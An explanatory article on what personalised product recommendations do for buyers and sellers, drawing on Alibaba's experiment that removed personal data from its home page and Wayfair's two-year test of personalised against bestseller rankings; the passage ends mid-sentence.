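# What personalised recommendations do for sellers and consumers, and what happens when they are removed

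## How product recommendation works and how its gains are counted

A recommender system is software that selects a few products from a large catalogue for an online shop or streaming service to show a visitor. A recommendation is personalised when the selection or its order depends on data about that visitor, such as her past clicks and purchases or the country she is browsing from. Amazon and Zalando use personalised recommendations in their product displays, Netflix on its home page, and Booking.com in its suggestions of places to stay. When personalisation is switched off, everyone usually sees the same list of the most popular products.

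The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) note in their review *Artificial intelligence recommendations*. Whether anyone gains from using that option depends on a chain of effects, from what people see to what they buy, which sellers make the sale, and what those sellers later charge. Economists who measure different parts of this chain have reached different conclusions.

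### Filling a small screen

The Swiss retailer Digitec Galaxus lists more than 25 million products. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) reports that the strip of "similar items" on its product pages holds up to 16 products, of which a standard desktop screen shows four and a half before the visitor scrolls. Shopify, whose software runs the online shops of millions of merchants, has to choose from billions of products. No program can examine billions of products closely in the time a page takes to load, so recommenders work in stages, with each stage doing more computation on each of fewer products. *E2E-GRec* (2025) gives the usual industrial sequence as candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

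Product recommendations are based on buyers' behaviour. For each buyer, Shopify keeps a dated sequence of clicks, additions to the cart, favourites and purchases. Some of this data stops being useful as it ages. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose training data excluded clicks older than 30 days and cart additions older than 90 days, but kept purchases of any age.

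At Galaxus, the program next retrieves the products most similar to the one on the page. Two products count as similar if visitors tend to look at both in one session. The program then discards products that fail a strict requirement, such as being in stock. A statistical model estimates the probability that a visitor will click or order each remaining product, using features such as price, ratings, recent sales and whether this visitor has seen the item before. The program sorts the products by that probability and makes a few last adjustments, some for marketing reasons. A platform's own commercial interest can most easily influence the results at this final stage.

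Scoring a product that a visitor has never seen requires evidence from other people. Collaborative filtering, the classic method, uses a table with a row for every user and a column for every product. Each filled cell holds the rating that user gave that product. Calvano and colleagues say that typically 1 to 5 per cent of cells are filled, and the method predicts the rest. A common technique, matrix factorisation, gives each user a short list of numbers and each product a list of the same length. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If a user's numbers are (2, 1) and a lamp's are (1.5, 0.5), the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. A second lamp with (0.5, 2) gets 3, so the first lamp ranks higher for this user. For a user with (1, 2), the first lamp gets 2.5 and the second gets 4.5, so the second ranks higher.

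The algorithm sets these numbers by searching for the values that bring its predictions closest to the ratings people left. The numbers need not correspond to anything nameable, such as a liking for modern design. Because everyone's ratings help to determine every product's numbers, one person's purchases affect what a stranger sees. The method doesn't work for a product with no ratings, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Content-based filtering avoids this problem by comparing a product's attributes with those of things the user liked before, but it depends on how well the seller described the product.

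The largest shops have moved to language models. Shopify's model reads a buyer's history and generates the code of a product she might want next. Related products share parts of their codes, so a new listing can benefit from what buyers did with those products. Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, uses a similar design for a home-page feed that serves hundreds of millions of people a day. In *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report*, Taobao's RecGPT Team (2026) justify the change partly by arguing that the older methods, which match patterns in past behaviour, amplify what a user has already revealed and underserve products outside the mainstream.

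After the page loads, the visitor's response goes back into the data. The choice of which response counts as success matters a good deal. Weiss and colleagues trained three otherwise identical scoring models, one on clicks, one on cart additions and one on orders, and tested them against each other for twelve days in 2025. The model trained on orders lost a few clicks, but its gain in gross merchandise value (GMV, the total value of goods sold) was more than five times that of the model trained on clicks.

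Measuring recommendations against past sales is also difficult because buyers cannot purchase a product they were never shown. When Kangaspunta and colleagues test their system this way, a good suggestion earns no credit if buyers never had a chance to see it. Calvano and colleagues describe a loop that can follow, in which products that are popular early get recommended and so become more popular. Recommendations can also become repetitive, since most of what a Shopify buyer interacts with next is something she has already seen. In one test, the top 50 recommendations contained about 29 per cent of the products that buyers purchased in the following week, but only about 6 per cent of the purchases that were new to the buyer, even after engineers had added training examples made up entirely of first-time purchases. Introducing people to products they did not know about is often given as the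 main benefit of personalisation, but it is evidently harder than recommending familiar ones.

A bestseller list requires only a count of sales, and it serves people well to the extent that their tastes coincide. A search box uses what the shopper types, such as "trail running shoes". A recommender has no such query, so it infers what she wants from her history. These methods can overlap in practice, because Shopify can also use a buyer's profile to order her search results. Still, losing personalisation would probably matter less where buyers can say what they want, and more where they do not know that the product exists.

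### Value, price and effort

To say whether a recommendation did any good, economists need a unit. Let v be the most that this particular buyer would pay for the product, p its price, c what it costs the seller to supply, and s the time and effort she spends finding and inspecting products, expressed in money. Then:

- consumer surplus = v − p − s
- seller profit = p − c
- the sum of the two = v − c − s

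The textbook definition of consumer surplus, in OpenStax's *3.5 Demand, Supply, and Efficiency*, is what people would have paid minus what they did pay. Work on online markets also subtracts the search cost s, because recommenders are largely meant to save effort. Match quality, meaning how well a product suits the person who gets it, enters through v, what the buyer would have paid. If the platform takes a commission, it comes out of the seller's margin, p − c. This doesn't change the sum of consumer surplus, seller profit and platform revenue, which equals social welfare if nobody else bears a cost.

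The price cancels out when the buyer's and seller's gains are added together. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) bases a design rule on this: leaving costs aside, a recommender that maximises their joint gain should recommend the products the buyer is willing to pay the most for.

Suppose a buyer wants a desk lamp. The bestseller is worth 30 to her, and a less common lamp, which she would see only on a personalised page, is worth 38. Each costs 12 to supply.

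| What happens | v | p | c | s | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the bestseller | 30 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| She buys the recommended lamp | 38 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| The recommended lamp costs more | 38 | 26 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| It costs 40, so she goes back to the bestseller | 30 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The recommendation adds 9 to the sum, 8 from the better match and 1 from saved effort. Raising the price from 20 to 26 moves 6 from the buyer to the seller and leaves the sum at 25. At 40, the lamp costs more than it is worth to her, so she buys the bestseller instead. Her effort inspecting the lamp is wasted, and the sum falls to 15. Economists call the loss from a worthwhile trade that doesn't happen a deadweight loss.

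With one buyer, a price increase either transfers money from the buyer to the seller or stops the sale. In a market of many buyers with different values, almost any increase does some of both. Even when the sale goes ahead, the higher price leaves the buyer worse off. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) simulates hotel bookings in which higher prices turn consumers' gain from personalisation into a loss.

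### Why sales are a poor measure

In the table's first two rows the buyer spends 20, so GMV stays the same even though the sum rises from 16 to 25. GMV can also rise while the sum falls. Suppose the page shows her only a designer lamp that costs 30 to supply, sells for 35 and is worth 36 to her, again with a search cost of 1. She buys it, so GMV is 75 per cent higher than with the bestseller, but the sum is 5 instead of 16.

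Platforms mostly publish figures of the first kind. The RecGPT Team reports that its new system raised GMV in Taobao's feed by 3.97 per cent. That is a large amount of money at Taobao's size, but the figure does not estimate v, c or s. The new system was also compared with Taobao's previous personalised system, so the figure does not measure the value of personalisation itself.

Returned goods complicate the count further. Li, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence*, model two sellers whose customers learn only after delivery whether a product suits them. Everyone looks at the prominent seller first, so it gets more orders. It also gets more returns, because the first product has already disappointed most of the other seller's visitors, who therefore have less reason to return the second. If each return costs enough, the prominent seller earns less than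 its rival. More returns do not necessarily mean lower welfare, because in the same model a higher chance that an inspected product suits the buyer increases both the number of returns and social welfare.

A full count also includes the seller who lost the sale. In the lamp example, the maker of the recommended lamp earns 8 and the maker of the bestseller forgoes 8, so sellers as a group gain nothing and the whole improvement of 9 goes to the buyer. A researcher who asked only the winning seller would record a gain of 8, all of it taken from a competitor, and would miss the buyer's 9.

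### Small sellers and niche products

Claims that personalisation helps "the little guy" tend to conflate small sellers with niche products. A small seller has low revenue on the platform, while a niche product appeals to few people or differs from the mainstream. A one-person shop can sell mainstream products, such as ordinary phone chargers, and a publishing conglomerate can sell niche ones, such as an edition of medieval Welsh verse. Kaye illustrates his argument with an imaginary "Elvis Hotel", which most travellers would pass over and a few would pay a lot for. The hotel would be a niche product whether it belonged to a chain or to a retired couple.

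Shopify's software treats niche products and small sellers separately. When its engineers grade search results, they combine relevance with four quality signals: the product's ratings, its popularity, the prevalence of its brand and the shop's sales. A perfectly relevant product that gets zero on all four signals scores 46.7 out of 100. The same signals decide which listing appears when several near-identical ones share a code. That rule probably works against a small shop selling the same charger as a large one, but it doesn't affect an unusual product with no close duplicates. So a change that makes niche products more visible may do little for small sellers. Taobao's claims differ in the same way. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) credits the first version of the system with more equal exposure across merchants, whereas the team's concern in 2026 was long-tail items.

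### Experiments and structural models

The most direct way to learn what personalisation does is to switch it off for a random group of people. Alibaba did this on its home page, and sales to the affected customers fell very sharply, according to *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*. Because the group is chosen at random, a difference in purchases too large to be chance must come from the algorithm.

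That inference works because both groups see the same catalogue, sellers and prices over the same weeks. These shared conditions also limit what the test can measure. A hotel that would charge more under personalisation posts one price to everybody during the test, so the comparison cannot reveal the increase. The groups can also affect each other. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) deals with participants who compete for the same limited stock, where a purchase in one group can leave less for the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines tests in which both algorithms train on everyone's clicks. If the new algorithm gets its users to consume more recent items, the old one learns the pattern and starts to recommend them as well. The company wants to know how results would differ if everyone had the new algorithm instead of the old one, and a test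 on part of the users may overstate or understate that difference.

An experiment also records only clicks, orders and prices, so economists have to infer v and s. They do this with a structural model, a set of equations for how buyers and sellers decide, which they fit to data and then use to simulate situations nobody has observed. In *The Use of Structural Models in Econometrics*, Low and Meghir (2017) see the ability to analyse untried policies as the main benefit of such models. In Kaye's model, a traveller compares the expected benefit of inspecting another hotel with the effort of doing so, and each hotel sets its price knowing that the price affects its place in the list. Kaye can then change the recommender in the model, let hotels adjust their prices, and finally let travellers revise what they expect of the list.

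The method's weakness is that its results depend on the model's assumptions. If travellers click the top hotel because they trust the ranking, a model that accounts only for effort will greatly overestimate the effort of scrolling. Kaye's data helped somewhat with this problem because Expedia, the travel site, had shown results in random order for a third of the searches. Clicks and bookings in those searches were still concentrated near the top.

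Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue for combining randomised trials with models, since trials can make models more credible and models can extend trial results to untested situations. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* combines them by measuring the change in purchases in a randomised experiment at an online retailer, then using a model of search to estimate consumer surplus from shoppers' behaviour. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used an experiment to check a model of Netflix viewers' choices. They used the model to predict how viewers would switch between titles when recommendations changed, then compared the predictions with a trial that changed recommendations at random, and found a correlation of 0.86. They still decline to put a precise value on what users gain. In their model, a recommendation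 adds to a title's appeal, and the model does not separate viewers who learned something useful about a film from those who simply noticed it.

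## Switching off personalisation at Alibaba

On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, Alibaba ran an experiment on 555,800 customers of its Chinese shopping app. It stopped using personal data to choose the home-page products shown to a random half of them. Two academics, Tianshu Sun and Zhe Yuan, worked on the experiment with three Alibaba researchers and reported it in 2024 in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*. Home-page sales to the affected customers fell by 81 per cent, though some summaries omit that this figure covers only the home page. The same customers bought more through the search box, and their combined spending through the home page and search fell by about 5 per cent.

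### The same products for everyone

Yuan, Chen and colleagues use the same experiment to study searching in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, and describe its set-up. The platform had about two billion listings from tens of millions of sellers. In the app, a customer could type into a search bar or scroll through an endless feed of recommended products. Sellers could not pay for a place in this feed. It used a form of collaborative filtering that drew on data about products, merchants and the customer, including her demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases.

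For the treatment group, the researchers withheld the customer's data from the recommendation algorithm. They did not change the rest of the algorithm or the search engine. This was a much bigger change than the ones companies routinely test. Most of those tests compare two recommenders of similar quality, and Yuan and colleagues point out that such small differences are unlikely to change how people use the rest of the site.

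Without personal data, the algorithm fell back on popularity. According to a summary from Sun's business school in Beijing, CKGSB (2024), the number of different products on the home page dropped from 4 million to around 280,000. The top 1,000 products took almost 90 per cent of all views. Yuan and colleagues put the Gini index of views at about 0.97, where 1 would mean a single product got every view. The most recommended products each appeared more than 30,000 times. The treatment group's product views totalled roughly 22 million, so the 279,000 or so products outside the top 1,000 averaged about eight views each.

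The mix of products changed as well. Furniture and grocery made up 13 per cent of the products that customers saw on the home page in the control group and 83 per cent in the treatment group, while the share of clothes fell from 36 per cent to 5. The platform's "furniture" category includes pillows and tableware, and its "grocery" category includes bin bags and cushions. Yuan and colleagues suspect that household goods did well because nearly everyone buys them, but they treat the algorithm as a black box and do not rule out other explanations.

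A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 2 per cent of visitors would click on a pack of bin bags. A dress appeals to only one visitor in ten, and 12 per cent of those visitors would click on it, so its overall click rate is 1.2 per cent. An algorithm with no data on the visitor should show the bin bags. With personal data, it can show the dress to the tenth of visitors who might like it. If it can find equally suitable dresses for everyone else in the same catalogue, the click rate rises from 2 per cent to 12 per cent.

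Alibaba could probably have built a better non-personalised page than this one, for instance by reserving some places for each department so that household goods did not crowd out clothes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one alternative to the normal feed. The experiment therefore measures the value of personal data to a system that Alibaba designed around it. That value is probably higher than it would be if the normal feed were compared with the best possible page that doesn't use personal data.

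### Losses on the home page

The average customer in the control group viewed 117 products on the home page and clicked on 5.3 of them. About one customer in 45 placed an order there. In the treatment group, the average customer viewed 78 products and clicked on 0.9, and about one in 320 ordered. GMV per customer was 1.363 in the control group and 0.257 in the treatment group. Yuan and colleagues do not name the currency unit.

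Nearly all of the fall in orders came from a fall in clicks. Customers in the treatment group viewed a third fewer products than those in the control group, and clicked on 1.1 per cent of what they viewed instead of 4.5 per cent. Together, these two effects reduced clicks by 84 per cent. Customers who did click ordered almost as often as those in the control group, with roughly 3.6 orders per thousand clicks against 4.2. They were presumably the ones for whom a bestseller happened to be a good match, so the similar order rate doesn't show that popular products suited most people nearly as well.

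Small sellers lost a larger proportion of their home-page business than large ones. CKGSB gives the following falls:

| | Home-page views | Home-page GMV |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium sellers | −54% | −90% |
| Leading sellers | −27% | −79% |

Sales through the home page fell by 90 per cent for small and medium sellers and by 79 per cent for leading sellers. The difference matters, but the loss to leading sellers was still large. Nevertheless, a University of Southern California article on *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* concludes that the restriction did not significantly affect large, well-known merchants. Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024) goes further and reports that larger sellers received more exposure.

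Some of this confusion may come from mixing up shares and totals. If CKGSB's two groups cover all sellers, its percentages imply that leading sellers' share of home-page views rose from about 76 to 84 per cent, and their share of home-page GMV from roughly 80 to 90 per cent, while both totals fell sharply. Leading sellers also accounted for about four-fifths of the lost home-page GMV, because they had been making most of the sales there.

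These figures group sellers by size, so they don't show what happened to niche products. The published abstract of *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes the worst-affected sellers as "niche merchants", but the concentration of views on 1,000 products is better evidence that niche products lost visibility.

Browsing and purchases fell most among women, people from smaller cities and towns, and newcomers to the site, according to the University of Southern California article. CKGSB also lists people with low purchasing power. The result for newcomers is a little surprising, because Alibaba has less data about them to lose. Newcomers may be worse at finding things by other means. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better when the recommendations deteriorated. Women may have lost more because clothes nearly vanished from the home page, and women's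 clothing is a large category that men rarely buy.

In *Understanding Big Data*, Bolton, Holmström and colleagues (2021) infer from an earlier version of these results that everyone suffers significant welfare losses without personal data, especially the poor and otherwise disadvantaged. Sun co-wrote the report, which came from the Luohan Academy, a research institute that Alibaba set up. The experiment recorded only views, clicks and purchases, so it cannot measure any group's welfare loss, but it does show that some groups depended on the personalised page more than others.

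### Adding up the home page and search

A customer who finds nothing she likes on the home page can still search for "linen dress". Yuan and colleagues found that the worse recommendations led some customers to search who otherwise would not have, and led those who would have searched anyway to search more.

The table gives averages per customer from the study's June 2023 working paper. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. The last column adds the two channels together.

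| Per customer | Home page, control group | Change without personal data | Search, control group | Change without personal data | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | 116.9 | −39.03 (0.46) | 120.1 | +8.53 (0.79) | −13% |
| Clicks | 5.284 | −4.416 (0.019) | 4.935 | +0.310 (0.031) | −40% |
| Orders | 0.0221 | −0.0190 (0.0004) | 0.106 | +0.0075 (0.0012) | −9% |
| GMV | 1.363 | −1.106 (0.050) | 9.109 | +0.584 (0.321) | −5% |

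GMV per control customer was 1.363 + 9.109 = 10.472 across both channels. Without personal data, GMV fell by 1.106 on the home page and rose by 0.584 in search, a net loss of 0.522, or 5.0 per cent of the total. The same calculation for orders gives a net loss of 0.0115 from a total of 0.1281, or 9.0 per cent.

The 81 per cent fall shrinks so much when the two channels are combined mainly because the home page was a minor sales channel. It accounted for about half of the products people viewed and half of their clicks, but only 13 per cent of GMV. A click in search was about five times as likely to lead to an order as a click on the home page. Even if search had made up for none of the lost sales, the loss across the two channels would have been about 11 per cent.

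Search replaced 7 per cent of the lost clicks, 39 per cent of the lost orders and 53 per cent of the lost GMV. It recovered few of the clicks, probably because much of the clicking on the home page was idle browsing, which people had no reason to repeat in the search bar. It recovered a larger share of GMV than of orders because the extra orders in search were larger on average than those lost from the home page.

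The estimate for GMV is imprecise, however, because most customers bought nothing that day and a few spent a lot. Judging by the standard errors, spending through search had a standard deviation of about 120, against a mean of 9. If the errors in the two channels are unrelated, the standard error of the net change in GMV is about 0.325, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 11 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with no overall loss of GMV, and also with a loss about twice the central estimate. The estimate that search made up for half of the lost sales is equally imprecise, with a corresponding interval from slightly below zero to 110 per cent.

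The fall in orders is much more certain. Its standard error is about 0.0013, which gives an interval from 7 to 11 per cent. Both calculations should account for the correlation between a customer's purchases in the two channels, which Yuan and colleagues do not report, but whatever it is, only the interval for GMV includes zero.

Personalisation on the home page led people to buy more, and probably increased total spending, but by much less than the home-page figures suggest. Harvard Business Review reports an 81 per cent decline in purchases. Bolton and colleagues say that transactions fell by 86 per cent and conclude that the market would be vastly smaller without personal data. The 86 per cent figure is the fall in home-page orders, which is nearly ten times the fall across both channels. A platform that judges its recommender by home-page sales makes a similar mistake, because it credits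 the recommender with purchases that customers would otherwise have made through search.

The sum is incomplete because the study covers only the home page and search, which Yuan and colleagues think are probably the two most prominent channels. People can also buy in other ways, such as by going directly to a seller's page. If customers also turned to these other channels when they didn't find what they wanted on the home page, the true loss was smaller than 9 per cent of orders.

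The sales figures also leave out the effort of thinking up a query and looking through the results. This effort lowers the consumer surplus of someone who finds her dress through search. But customers in the treatment group scrolled past 39 fewer products on the home page, and some of them may have valued the time saved. We can't tell from the experiment which effect was larger.

### What people searched for

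Yuan and colleagues explain the extra searching by distinguishing two states a shopper can be in. In *demand fulfilment*, she arrives knowing what she wants. The home page and search are then substitutes, because she searches only if she doesn't see the right dress on the home page. In *demand formation*, she arrives without a definite want and forms one from what she sees. She might scroll past some attractive storage boxes, realise that her kitchen is a mess, and search for more boxes to compare. The home page and search are then complements, because showing her more of something makes her search for it more.

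The experiment allowed a test of this idea because it cut some categories on the home page and expanded others:

| Category | Products viewed on the home page | Products viewed in search |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | −91% | +9% |
| Shoes, luggage and bags | −94% | no change |
| Baby clothes | −95% | no change |
| Furniture | +328% | +26% |
| Grocery | +320% | +26% |

Clothes fit the description of demand fulfilment, since they almost vanished from the home page and people went looking for them. People saw over four times as much furniture and grocery on the home page and then searched for more, which looks more like demand formation. Views of shoes and baby clothes in search did not increase, so the results can't be fully explained by customers with a bad home page searching more across every category.

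Yuan and colleagues took the category that each customer had clicked on most in the previous 30 days without buying as the one she was interested in. Leaving furniture and grocery aside, the home page showed over 90 per cent less each of that category and of the others. In search, customers viewed 10 per cent more products in the category they were interested in, while the change in the other categories was almost exactly zero, with a small standard error. People apparently made an effort to replace the recommendations they cared about and didn't miss the rest. Clothes were probably the main interest of many more customers than shoes or baby clothes were, which would explain why people turned to search for clothes and not for shoes.

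Even customers whose main interest was something else viewed 30 per cent more furniture and grocery products in search. They were probably not looking for products the home page had stopped showing them, because it was showing them far more furniture and groceries than usual.

Customers' search queries give some further support. Yuan and colleagues classed each customer's first query as generic if it named a type of product without any details. Among those who searched for furniture or grocery, the share of generic queries was 13 to 19 per cent higher in the treatment group, and the queries were not longer than usual. Among those who searched in the category they had been interested in, generic queries were no more common, but the average query was 4 per cent longer. Longer queries suggest that people had something definite in mind, since "red T-shirt with flowers" is more specific than "red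 T-shirt".

This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Only people who search have a query to analyse, and the experiment changed who searched. If the worse home page led people who rarely use the search bar to search, and such people tend to type short generic phrases, the average query would change even if nobody wanted anything different. The results for categories that customers had shown little interest in also fit the theory less neatly, because queries there became both more generic and slightly longer.

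The category figures also affect how to interpret the recovery in search. Customers in the treatment group viewed 8.5 more products in search on average, of which 4.0 were clothes and 3.8 were furniture or grocery. So nearly half of the extra browsing was for the kinds of household goods the new home page promoted. The study doesn't break down the extra spending by category, but some of it was probably on things like cushions, bought by people who would have bought a dress if the home page had shown them one. Total sales can recover even when customers buy different things, and a customer who buys a cushion may or may not be as happy as she would have been with the dress.

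For the same reason, the experiment is not a reliable guide to the effects of other changes to the home page. Yuan and colleagues estimate that each product view lost on the home page led to 0.22 more product views in search. But the experiment changed both which products appeared and how many products people viewed, and both could affect searching. If Alibaba had shortened the feed and kept it personalised, the estimate might have been quite different.

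### Small sellers and the longer run

The main text of Yuan and colleagues' paper does not divide the extra search spending by seller size, but a rough calculation shows how much of it small and medium sellers would have needed to break even. CKGSB's percentages imply that they had about a fifth of home-page GMV, or 0.26 per customer, and they lost 90 per cent of that, or about 0.23. Search gained 0.584 in total, so they would have needed about 40 per cent of the gain to recover their losses. This is twice their share of home-page sales, so it seems somewhat unlikely, though not impossible. Longer and more specific queries could lead buyers to small shops with unusual products, but a search engine that favours products with a strong sales record would direct buyers away from them. Leading sellers lost about 0.87 per customer on the home page, so on the central estimate even the whole gain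 in search would not have covered their losses.

The experiment was also very short. Some customers who did not find what they wanted that day may have bought it the next day, in which case the results overstate the loss. Over several weeks, people might learn to go straight to the search bar, which would reduce the loss further, or they might get bored and shop somewhere else. For reasons like these, Yuan and colleagues warn against extending their findings to longer periods.

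Sellers had no chance to respond either, because the treatment group was a tiny fraction of Alibaba's hundreds of millions of buyers and few sellers would have noticed a change in their sales. If Alibaba made the same change for everyone, about 1,000 products would receive most of the views on the country's largest shopping platform. Their sellers might raise prices or run out of stock, and other sellers would have a strong incentive to get onto the list, perhaps by temporarily cutting prices to increase sales.

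A legal ban on using personal data might also differ from the experiment by covering search. Search would suffer less than the home page because it could still use the buyer's query. But customers in the experiment fell back on a search engine that worked as well as before, and under a broader ban it might work less well.

Finally, a one-day test ends before most buyers have received their orders, so it can't show whether the products suited them, whether they sent them back, or whether they returned to the site to buy again. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, measured returns and repeat purchases in their experiments at Wayfair, a large American online retailer.

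## Personalised and bestseller rankings compared at Wayfair

Wayfair's experiment lasted two years, whereas Alibaba's ran for only seven hours. From January 2020 to December 2021, Wayfair showed personalised product rankings to a random half of more than 9 million shoppers and a list of bestsellers to the other half. Korganbekova and Zuber analysed the results. Zuber worked at Wayfair, which supplied its data and its personalisation algorithm. Because the test ran for so long, they could see whether shoppers kept what they bought and came back to buy more.

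### What the two groups saw

The experiment covered the pages that list a whole category of products. Someone who searches Wayfair for "dining chairs" gets an ordered list drawn from more than 30,000 products, with at least 48 to a page. For the personalised group, an algorithm filled roughly the first 72 places based on the sequence of chairs the shopper had viewed on earlier visits. A shopper who had clicked only on blue chairs would find blue chairs at the top next time. Shoppers in the other group all saw the same popular chairs, even though Wayfair had their browsing histories.

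The most detailed results are for the 635,267 people who shopped for dining chairs, which had a median price of $350. Personalisation moved the 50 bestselling products down to a median position of 74, on the second page, and moved less popular products up by a median of 241 places.

The change was still milder than the one at Alibaba. Wayfair had no data to personalise with on a shopper's first visit, so both groups saw bestsellers then, and only about 36 per cent of the people in the experiment had browsed the site before it began. Everyone had also said what kind of product they wanted, so a shopper looking for dining chairs saw bestselling dining chairs, whereas Alibaba's home page without personal data showed mostly household goods, whatever the customer wanted. Product pages in both groups also showed four similar items, so a shopper in the bestseller group who clicked on a blue chair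 could easily find others like it.

### Effects on sales

| Change with personalisation | Dining chair shoppers | Shoppers with a browsing history | All shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 635,267 | 3.1 million | 9.8 million |
| Odds of clicking on anything | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Odds of buying | +1.4% | +1.8% | +1.7% |
| Revenue | +2.1% | +2.0% | +0.9% |
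| Platform profit | +1.5% | +1.3% | +0.6% |

Personalisation increased sales slightly. The changes in clicking and buying are changes in odds, which are a little larger than the changes in probability. If 30 shoppers in 100 buy something, a 1.4 per cent increase in the odds brings the number to 30.3. The revenue and profit figures are rough, because they come from regressions on logarithms and most people in the sample spent nothing. The lower figures in the last column may only reflect a larger share of non-buyers.

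Profit rose by less than revenue, probably because bestsellers are more profitable for Wayfair. Chairs that look like many others have higher markups, and Wayfair often ships bestsellers cheaply from its own distribution centres. Wayfair loses some of this advantage when a ranking moves sales towards less common chairs.

Buyers in the personalised group chose products that cost 0.5 per cent more on average, which is less than $2 on a $350 chair. They also bought 0.9 per cent more units. Korganbekova and Zuber found no clear difference in Wayfair's profit from these buyers, so the extra revenue doesn't seem to have come from pushing people towards high-margin products. We can't tell from sales figures whether buyers found the more expensive products worth the extra money.

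### Returns and repeat purchases

A shopper buys a chair based on what she expects from pictures, the price and other people's reviews, and sees how it looks in her kitchen only after it arrives. She can then return it if she is disappointed, or may buy more if she is pleased. Returns and repeat purchases are therefore better evidence of match quality than sales, which a prominent position can increase even when the product is a poor match. They are still imperfect evidence, because returning furniture is a nuisance and people presumably keep some chairs they regret buying.

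The 10 per cent fall in returns reported in the paper's abstract applies only to people in the personalised group who bought a product the algorithm had chosen for them. The regression implies that they returned about 5.6 per cent of these products, compared with 6.1 per cent of purchases in the bestseller group. When people in the personalised group bought other dining chairs, they returned them about as often as the bestseller group did. Across all product categories, they returned these other purchases about 1 per cent more often.

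Only about 4 per cent of the personalised group's purchases seem to have been of products the algorithm chose. This share is inferred from the regression's standard errors, which depend on how many purchases there were of each kind. Another of the paper's tables gives a similar share, with 2,123 purchases of personalised products among 66,738. A 10 per cent fall in the return rate for 4 per cent of purchases lowers the group's overall return rate by 0.4 per cent of its level, which is too little to distinguish from zero in these data. So the experiment doesn't show that personalisation reduced returns overall.

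Buyers of personalised products also weren't a random selection, because they had visited the site before and may have thought about the purchase for longer. The algorithm can recommend chairs that a shopper has already examined. Someone who has considered a chair for two weeks is probably less likely to return it, regardless of how the list was ranked.

The evidence from repeat purchases is somewhat better, because it compares all the buyers in each group. Customers often buy one or two dining chairs and come back for the rest of the set, perhaps after trying them out. A week after the first purchase, the two groups were equally likely to have bought again in the same category. Between 30 and 500 days after the first purchase, the odds were 2.2 to 3.9 per cent higher in the personalised group. The abstract's figure of 2.3 per cent matches the one-year result and amounts to roughly half a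 percentage point. Across all categories, the increases were between 1.2 and 1.9 per cent.

Satisfaction with the first chair may not explain all of this. Customers in the personalised group continued to see personalised rankings, which could put the same chair back at the top of the page when they wanted three more. Customers in the bestseller group might have had to look harder for it. According to slides that Korganbekova and Zuber prepared in October 2024, customers in the personalised group also wrote reviews that were 1.5 per cent more positive. Personalisation probably did improve match quality at Wayfair, but only slightly.

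Personalised ranking also seems to have saved shoppers some effort. Those in the personalised group were 1.9 per cent less likely to filter the list, and those who bought something took 3.6 per cent fewer days to do so. The personalised group also scrolled through about 84 fewer products per visit, down from an average of 109. That fall is surprisingly large, since the other effects were only a few per cent and both groups saw the same list on their first visit. Personalisation plausibly reduced scrolling, but it would be unwise to rely on the size of this estimate.

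### Small sellers

Personalisation led people to buy less popular products. The products the personalised group bought had earned 6 per cent less revenue before the experiment than those the bestseller group bought, and had sold 5 per cent fewer units. Their average sales rank was 94 places lower, but with an average rank of around 13,000, this was a fairly small shift.

Several figures describe what this did for sellers, and they are easy to confuse:

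| Sellers | What the figure compares | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers with below-median past revenue | Personalised group with bestseller group | +20% |
| Brands with few products | Personalised with non-personalised placements | +30% to +87% |
| Brands with many products | Personalised with non-personalised placements | +3% to +6% |
| Less experienced sellers | Overall effect, from the slides | +3.2% to +4.1% |
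| "Mid-niche" sellers | Overall effect, from the slides | +2.2% |

The 87 per cent figure is the median for one of five groups of brands, grouped by the number of products they carry. It compares what brands earn from placements (appearances of a product on a shopper's page) that the algorithm personalised with what they earn from ordinary ones. The figures in the slides, however, appear to describe a seller's total revenue, most of which may not depend on personalised placements. If a small brand earns $100, of which $5 comes from the positions that personalisation affects, an 87 per cent increase on the $5 adds about $4, or about 4 per cent of the brand's total revenue.

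Both kinds of figure could therefore be right, but a seller deciding whether personalisation matters to her business should look at the second. The 20 per cent figure is harder to reconcile with the slides. It amounts to $79 on a base of $396, which is so small that a few extra sales of $350 chairs make a large percentage difference.

Korganbekova and Zuber also report that products from sellers with below-median revenue were 15 per cent more likely to appear on the first two pages, and in their slides they report a 19 per cent gain in visibility for less experienced sellers. Taken literally, the baseline in the regression behind the first figure implies that 99.8 per cent of these sellers' products were on the first two pages anyway, which can't be true of a category with 30,000 products. The large jumps in rank are better evidence that small sellers became more visible.

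### Measuring niche products by their pictures

Korganbekova and Zuber define a niche product as one that looks unlike the others in its category. To measure how alike products look, they trained a neural network on more than 1.5 million photographs of about 320,000 products. The network converts each photograph into a list of 512 numbers. They trained it on pairs of photographs, adjusting it to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same product and different lists for pictures of different products. As a result, products that look alike get similar lists.

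They then compared products by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For lists a and b, it is

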